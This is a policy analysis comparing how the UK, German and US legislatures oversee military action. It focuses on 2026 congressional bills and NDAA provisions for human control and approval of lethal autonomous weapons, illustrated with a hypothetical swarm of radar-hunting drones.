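A convention developed after Tony Blair let the Commons vote on the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. In 2011 the government acknowledged that the Commons should have an opportunity to debate before troops were committed, except in an emergency. A convention is a political habit that courts do not enforce, and this one calls for a debate but does not clearly require a vote. Ministers themselves judge whether an emergency exists.

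The British convention of consulting the Commons before military action had its greatest effect on August 29, 2013. David Cameron's government wanted to join American strikes on Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus, and the Commons rejected its motion by 285 votes to 272. Cameron accepted the result at once, although he had no legal duty to. Two days later President Obama acknowledged the British vote and announced that he would ask Congress to approve the strikes. Congress never held a final vote, because Syria agreed to give up its declared chemical weapons.

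Later governments used the exceptions. In August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of the Islamic State, in Syria, where the Commons had not approved military action. Cameron informed the Commons 17 days later and justified the strike as self-defence. In 2016 the government declined to put the convention into law, arguing that this would constrain commanders and invite lawsuits. In April 2018 Theresa May joined the United States and France in bombing Syrian chemical weapons sites two days before Parliament returned from holiday. She cited the need for speed and secrecy, and MPs debated the strikes afterwards. Rishi Sunak also did not seek MPs' approval before strikes on the Houthis in Yemen in January 2024.

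The attacks that British governments launched without a prior vote were brief air or drone strikes that put few British lives at risk, while the votes they did hold mostly concerned longer campaigns. Governments can most easily set aside a convention about committing "troops" when an operation involves hardly any. Autonomous weapons would fit this exception well because they suit short, secret operations.

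Parliament has even less say over which weapons enter service. The Commons approves the defence budget in large blocks, and no committee has to approve a contract. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems. It found a gap between the government's promises of responsible AI and its practice, and recommended:

- an operational definition of autonomous weapons, so that policy could refer to something specific
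- meaningful human control at every stage of a weapon's life
- a ban on AI in nuclear command and control
- a central role for Parliament in decisions on developing and using such weapons

The government replied in February 2024 that it shared many of these aims, but it declined to adopt a definition. Its policy since 2022 has been that weapons may not identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase is as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and ministers decide what it means. The defence ministry added detailed internal rules on AI in November 2024. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, linking sensors to weapons so that forces can strike faster. The Lords committee could ask ministers to explain these policies, but none of them needed a vote in Parliament.

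### Whether consent changed anything

*When Germany Sends Troops Abroad* (2013), from the Berlin think tank SWP, reports that by 2013 the Bundestag had approved more than 70 requests to send troops or extend a mission, rejected none, and decided urgent requests within days. The Hamburg commission also concluded that the Act had neither prevented deployments nor weakened the executive. This record contradicts the claim that legislatures are too slow to decide on going to war, at least for operations planned weeks ahead.

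Germany's record is weak evidence that requiring parliament's consent restrained anyone. A chancellor normally commands a majority, and rebels risk bringing down their own government. In 2001 Schröder tied the deployment of troops against al-Qaeda to a vote of confidence and won by 336 votes to 326, although many in the coalition opposed the mission. The restraint may come earlier, when ministers decide what to request. The Hamburg commission mentions a suspicion that the government never proposed extending its Afghan mission to the south because it feared losing the vote, but this kind of restraint cannot be proved. The requirement did make governments publish an area, a troop limit and an end date, which Americans have rarely had for the wars fought under the 2001 authorization.

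The only clear refusal in either country came in 2013, under Britain's weaker rule. One vote can't establish that a convention works better than a law, and the later strikes suggest that ministers learned from it not to ask Parliament. German ministers could not have avoided a vote so easily. The Bundestag's budget committee had the most measurable effect on a weapon, since it kept missiles off the Heron TP for almost four years. It could do so because one governing party had doubts, which faded when war returned to Europe.

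### What a presidential system could copy

A President does not lose office when Congress votes no, so American legislators could refuse a request without bringing down the government. They would probably refuse more often than the Bundestag, particularly when the other party controls Congress. A President also has less to fear from ignoring a refusal, because losing the vote does not end the presidency.

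The German form of request would transfer easily to the United States. An authorization from Congress could state the area and duration, as a signed finding would, and also cap the number of autonomous weapons. The end date matters most because it partly replaces the right of recall. After *Chadha*, Congress cannot withdraw its consent by simple resolution as the Bundestag can, but an authorization with an end date expires without a bill that the President could veto.

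Judicial enforcement would be much harder to copy. American courts limit standing based on their own reading of the Constitution, so a statute could not simply give the minority party in the House the rights that the FDP had in 2003.

The budget committee's veto would also conflict with *Chadha*, since a committee can hardly have a power that a whole chamber lacks. Congress could get a similar result by funding a weapon's development and testing in one year and withholding the money for production until it passed another law. A President who vetoed that second law would have no money to buy the weapon, so here a veto would leave the limit in place.

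## The bills of 2026 and the notice laws before them: what would bind

Congress has attached conditions to money for ground troops, bombing and prisoner transfers, but its laws on autonomous weapons so far mainly require the Pentagon to report what it has done. In 2026 legislators from both parties proposed stricter rules, and parts of some entered the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Several of these texts would require a named official, in every case someone who works for the President, to approve the 200 radar-hunting drones before they entered service.

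### Three laws that require only notice

Three recent defense acts each gave the Pentagon a duty to inform the congressional defense committees:

- Section 251 of the act for 2024 gives the defense secretary 30 days after changing Directive 3000.09 to notify the committees.
- Section 1066 of the act for 2025 requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
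- Section 1061 of the act for 2026 requires notice of waivers under the directive.

President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. LawAI, a legal research institute, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, many meant to speed up adoption. Others required the Pentagon to write its own rules, for example through a steering committee on advanced AI made up of its senior officials.

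If the Deputy Secretary waives senior review for the drones and a commander launches them the next day, the committees should learn of the waiver under section 1061. The deployment should appear in the next annual report, perhaps months after the drones destroyed the last radar. The committees could then question officials but could not cancel the waiver. A law to ground the drones would need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

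The notice laws also depend on how the Pentagon classifies its weapons and interprets its directive. If a service fields the drones as semi-autonomous weapons, it needs neither an approval nor a waiver, so it has nothing to report. If the Pentagon interpreted "specific target group" more loosely, the directive's text would stay the same, so section 251 arguably wouldn't apply.

Outsiders have little way to check whether the Pentagon has complied, because the information goes to committees, not the public. At least one annual report should have been due before July 2026, but that month Just Security still knew of no Pentagon statement on whether the department had deployed offensive autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon met the September 3 deadline for rewriting the directive, the committees should have had notice by October 3. Their members may therefore know whether a new directive exists,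 even though the public does not.

A notice law could even help the executive in a later dispute. A Congress that asks for notice of waivers seems to accept that officials may issue them. If the committees receive the notices and do nothing, government lawyers can point to that silence. Justice Jackson thought congressional silence could invite a President to act.

### The bills compared

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on March 17, 2026, less than three weeks after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, which would have kept AI out of nuclear targeting, followed on June 2. Two days later Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote a much longer bill,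 the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act (U.S. Senate, 2026). Representatives Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 16.

The Kelly, Schiff and Beyer–Barrett bills differ most in who approves a weapon and what happens if nobody does.

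| | Kelly | Schiff (HALO Act) | Beyer–Barrett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and engages targets without further human intervention | Identifies, selects *or* engages targets without further human intervention | As in Kelly's bill, but the rules also cover AI-enabled systems |
| Who approves | Pentagon's testing director, before fielding | The directive's senior officials, before development and before fielding | Nobody approves the weapon, but a person must oversee or approve lethal use |
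| Standard | "Ultimate human responsibility" | A commander's "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | "Human command responsibility", undefined |
| Main exemptions | Interceptors under human supervision | Interceptors unlikely to kill anyone, cyber tools, mines, software that only identifies targets | Missile defence and other interceptors |
| Waiver | None | None | None |
| Reports to Congress | After one year, then every six months for about five years | Every six months | Once, after a year |
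| Funding bar | None | None | None |
| Records | Target data, decision logic, operators' actions | Target data, decision logic, operators' actions | Names of the people responsible |
| Remedy | No fielding without a certificate | Stop using weapons that fail a review | None |
| Expiry | Reports only | None | Second check on targets ends after five years |

### Who would have to sign

Slotkin's bill would give the decision to the defense secretary. According to a summary on Congress.wiki, a site that tracks legislation, it would ban autonomous lethal force without strict human oversight unless the secretary personally signed a written waiver. Each waiver would last up to a year and could be renewed. The Pentagon would have five days to notify Congress and could put details in a classified annex. The one-year limit improves on the directive's waiver, which has no time limit.

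For certain waivers, the Pentagon would also need evidence that the AI made no more errors than people do. The directive has no such threshold, but its strictness would depend on how well people perform. If the benchmark were the 84 percent accuracy of human analysts in the Pentagon's 2024 data, the 200 drones could hit 32 wrong targets and still pass. An overall error rate also gives the same weight to missing a radar as to destroying an airport's transmitter.

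Kelly would give the decision to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The director would have to certify any weapon capable of attacking without human supervision before the Pentagon could field it. A team posing as the enemy would first try to jam and deceive it. Because the rule depends on what the weapon can do, a service could not avoid it by promising to keep an operator involved. The director would have to retest the weapon after any significant software update.

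The director is the best choice of approver in any of the bills, because the director does not have to buy the weapon or win the war with it. The director would also have 18 months to publish testing standards for the AI in autonomous weapons, so outsiders could finally see some benchmarks. But the President can remove the director, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. An office that small might approve weapons slowly or carelessly, and an impatient secretary would probably prefer careless approval to delay.

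Schiff's bill would keep the directive's reviewers and write their duties into law. The three senior officials in each round would have to verify the weapon jointly, and the bill has no provision for a waiver. It would also close a gap in the directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, which depends on how a service intends to use them. Under the bill, a weapon would be exempt only if it could not work autonomously.

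Schiff's bill would also make a "designated commander" responsible for each attack, or class of attacks, however much the software contributed. It defines that commander as the "highest ranking commissioned officer within the chain of command" with authority over the weapon. For a few drones in the Middle East, that could be the four-star head of Central Command, who would be legally responsible for "control" over strikes that officer did not know about. A better definition would name the officer who set the weapon's area and hours of operation.

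### What the wording leaves out

Kelly's standard would require the Pentagon to make weapons that people can supervise and stop, but only "when appropriate given system design". That qualification could undo much of the standard. A manufacturer that built the radar-hunting drones without a radio link could argue that supervision was inappropriate for that design, so the weapons that people can control least would be the easiest to excuse. Congress could require a link unless the director explained in writing why the mission made one impossible.

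Kelly's bill is stronger on learning from mistakes. It would create an incident database, modelled on aviation safety reporting, that includes cases where software picked a wrong target but nobody fired. It would also establish by law an office to reduce civilian harm, after Defense Secretary Hegseth's cuts to the existing teams.

Schiff's text contradicts itself on enforcement. About a year after enactment, the secretary would have to tell Congress which weapons complied and "immediately cease all use" of the rest. But the secretary could use the same submission to justify "continued use" while engineers fixed the problem. Another clause would require reports every six months justifying the continued fielding of noncompliant weapons. A Pentagon lawyer could reasonably argue that Congress expected some of those weapons to stay in service.

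The HALO Act's exemptions are also broader than its opening sections suggest. Its main requirements would probably not apply to Maven, although the bill would cover weapons that use AI to "recommend" targets, which seems to describe Maven. The bill exempts systems that are not weapons, as well as systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets. The exemption for non-weapons even extends to the bill's limits on domestic surveillance. Software that tracks people in the United States is not a weapon, so a literal reader could conclude that those limits do not apply to it.

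The Beyer–Barrett bill comes closer to covering Maven, because it applies to AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous weapons. For the first five years, a commander or operator would have to verify every target with a second source, or with data not generated solely by AI. This requirement is sensible, but it would not necessarily have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. An officer who checked Maven's output against the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated, human-maintained database would have satisfied the bill and hit the school anyway. The clause should limit how old the second source can be.

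The same bill requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for decisions to use a system for an "intentionally lethal purpose". Oversight alone, the weakest of the three, would meet this requirement. The word "intentionally" creates another gap, since the Pentagon could say that the drones' purpose was to destroy radars and that it merely foresaw the deaths of their crews.

Beyer said in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* that no machine should have the "power to decide to kill a human being on its own". The bill's language does not go that far, because an officer who watches a screen while a machine chooses the victims is providing oversight.

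### The defense bill and where it stands

The NDAA is the most likely vehicle for any of these ideas, because Congress passes one every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10. The committee's Republican majority accepted a text that, according to the Arms Control Association, largely followed a bill the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced two days earlier, with substantial parts of Kelly's bill added.

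The U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has sections on autonomous weapons policy, prohibited uses of AI and human oversight of force. They would require the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and Kelly's "ultimate human responsibility", which include supervision, a way to intervene, manual control when something fails, and records of how the system selected its targets. They would also write the directive's review into law, set testing criteria, create an incident database and ban machines from deciding on a nuclear launch.

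In its text, the committee largely endorses the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee's safeguards are therefore conditions on an expansion it supports.

The House version covers targeting software, which the others mostly miss. A subcommittee print from the House Armed Services Committee lists a section updating policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the Pentagon would have to issue or revise guidelines for AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, including planning attacks, developing targets and matching weapons to them.

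Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". He said that in conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how AI reaches a decision. But the House would only require guidelines for Maven, leaving the Pentagon to write them and decide how strict they are.

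Other sections of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) concern evidence. They include a pilot programme on technology for proving which person authorized an action, twice-yearly reports on the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and a report on the investigation into the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab.

The Iran war held up both versions. On July 14, Senate Democrats, some of whom had written the rules on autonomous weapons in their chamber's bill, blocked that bill over the administration's handling of the war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The House passed its version on July 22 by only 216 votes to 212, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services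 Committee, argued that supporting a defense bill meant "de facto supporting this war". House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a voter-identification measure that had already stalled in the Senate.

Congress had not enacted the bill by mid-November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, which summarizes a spending bill drafted that month, still cited the policy act by its Senate bill number. On November 30, the team planning the Autonomous Warfare Command was still preparing in case Congress did not pass the legislation the team wanted. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 expires, and its sponsors would have to start again in a Congress with fewer Republicans.

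### The radar-hunting drones under each text

Suppose each text became law as written, and the drones had no radio link.

| Text | Who would have to approve the drones | What the drones would face |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Three senior officials in each of two rounds, unless the Deputy Secretary waives the review | Allowed if approved |
| Slotkin | The defense secretary personally, at least once a year | Allowed under a waiver |
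| Kelly | The testing director, before fielding | Depends on whether supervision is "appropriate" for a drone without a link |
| Schiff | Three senior officials in each of two rounds, and a commander before any expansion of area or targets | Possible redesign, and no waiver |
| Beyer–Barrett | A commander or operator who verifies the targets | Probably unusable for five years on a literal reading |
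| Senate NDAA | The directive's senior officials, under a statute | Allowed if approved |
| House NDAA | Whoever the revised directive names | Allowed if approved |

The Kelly and Beyer–Barrett bills would add to the directive rather than replace it, so the drones would still need senior review. Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting would not affect the drones.

Beyer–Barrett, the shortest of the three bills, could be the strictest for these drones. The commander has to verify "any target", but nobody knows in advance which radars the drones will find. Without a link, nobody can check a radar between its detection and its destruction. The Pentagon would probably answer that the target is the class of radars, which the commander verified before launch. That check would offer little protection, because verifying a class doesn't show whether a particular transmitter belongs to an airport.

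The main requirements of Schiff's bill apply to weapons that use AI. Drones that compare signals with a stored list might not count as using AI, although the bill borrows a broad statutory definition of it. Drones that recognize radars in camera images certainly would. Two devices with the same mission and the same chance of killing a civilian could therefore face different rules. A requirement that depends on whether a person selected the target would avoid this.

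One of Schiff's rules would apply to any uncrewed weapon, with or without AI. If communications fail, the weapon must not attack individual targets, groups, classes or types that an authorized operator has not already selected. The 2012 directive had a similar rule, but only for semi-autonomous weapons. The new rule's wording seems to let an operator select a whole class in advance, such as "air-defence radars in this box". If so, drones that operate without communications could still attack those radars but could not switch to ships. Deleting the references to classes and types from the list of things an operator may select would make clear that an operator may not select a whole class.

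Schiff's bill also has a drafting flaw. Its list of exempt time-critical defences ends with "unmanned aircraft systems". The drafters presumably meant defences against enemy drones, but the wording seems to exempt drones themselves. The bill would still cover the radar-hunters, since the exemption applies only to interception and only if nobody's death is reasonably foreseeable.

### No vote on a weapon or its use

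None of these proposals would require Congress to vote on a class of autonomous weapon or on a particular use of one. Pentagon officials would decide on Kelly's certificate, Slotkin's waiver and Schiff's joint review. The Senate committee would mostly write existing executive practice into law, and the House would order the executive to revise that practice.

Writing current practice into law would still have value, because the Pentagon could no longer end the review on its own authority and officials who skipped it would be breaking the law. Under Justice Jackson's framework, a President who ordered them to skip it would be acting against the will of Congress. But exceptions would weaken the statute, so whether it keeps the Deputy Secretary's waiver matters more than how long its testing criteria are.

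The absence of a funding bar is harder to excuse because the same legislators use funding bars elsewhere. The House bill would limit construction of a new battleship until officials certified that its technology was ready, and it would withhold travel money from the defense secretary's office until the Pentagon submitted an assessment. Either method would suit autonomous weapons. Congress could withhold production money until the testing director issued a certificate, and travel money until the annual report under section 1066 arrived.

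None of the Kelly, Schiff or Beyer–Barrett bills gives anyone a right to sue. If the secretary fielded the drones without a certificate, legislators would have to rely on hearings, reports and the next year's budget. The Kelly and Schiff bills would protect people who report problems, which may help Congress learn of a breach that outsiders could not see.

### Five seconds to decide

Another proposal would guarantee humans five seconds to decide. The Kelly, Schiff and Beyer–Barrett bills set no minimum time. The closest provision, in Schiff's bill, allows but does not require testers to check whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment.

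The main advantage of a fixed minimum time is that it is easy to verify from a weapon's records. It would also prevent designers from counting half a second as supervision. But five seconds is too short for most purposes. At that rate, one officer could approve the 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war in about 83 minutes, without learning that any of them was a school. A strike on a building chosen days earlier can wait for a proper check.

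Five seconds is too long in missile defence, because a missile flying at three times the speed of sound crosses the Phalanx gun's range in about two seconds. The rule would need an exemption for interceptors, like those already in the bills.

Congress could instead require the Pentagon to measure how much time officers need to review a target. Testers could mix known mistakes, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks, into the targets under review and record how many the officers catch at different speeds. The minimum review time for each kind of target would then depend on the results, and would rise or fall as the software and training changed.

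### The objections and the sponsors' replies

A common objection is that legal definitions become outdated. William Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight", but warned that it would be difficult to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improved. The sponsors partly anticipated this problem by leaving the technical standards to the Pentagon. Beyer and Barrett also set their second-source check to expire after five years, so Congress would have to decide whether it was still useful. An expiry date suits a rule about today's software but not a rule about who is accountable for a death, which doesn't become obsolete.

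Enemy jamming is a more serious objection. Armies want autonomous drones largely because jamming cuts the link to the operator, so a rule that stops a weapon when it loses contact would let an enemy stop it by jamming. Kelly's bill calls for mechanisms to restore manual control of a jammed weapon, but manual control usually needs the connection that jamming has broken. The sponsors' main reply is to exempt interceptors, where delay is most dangerous. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who sponsored the Beyer–Barrett bill, also described it to Axios as helping the military "keep pace with emerging technologies".

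Beyer and Barrett's text would require the Pentagon to report after a year on how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. Critics of human control often assert that it causes forces to lose battles, and supporters often deny this. The report would give both sides some evidence, although the Pentagon would have an interest in finding delays.

Other critics object that the wording is too flexible. The Senate committee kept "appropriate levels of human judgment", which lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate. The committee's defence is that it also added specific features that a weapon must have. That helps if the features are mandatory, but in Kelly's bill, which supplied much of the language, most of them apply only as far as practicable and several only "when appropriate". Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, concluded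 that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians.

Critics of waivers can cite the directive, because one official can set aside its central safeguard. Slotkin would make the waiver personal, written and temporary, so that a secretary who approves a weapon cannot later blame a deputy. But a secretary could renew the waiver every year, which would make the exception the normal way to field autonomous weapons.

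Schiff's bill avoids this by having no waiver, but in an emergency a President might break an absolute rule openly and claim constitutional power to do so, as the Obama administration did over the Bergdahl exchange. An unpunished breach would weaken the rule for the next case.

Congress could allow an emergency waiver that lasts 60 days and can be extended only by a new law. The secretary could then act immediately but would have to stop using the drones if Congress did nothing. The waiver would not violate *Chadha*, because it would expire under the original statute rather than through a later veto by a committee or chamber. No other version of these bills would require a vote to keep an autonomous weapon in service.
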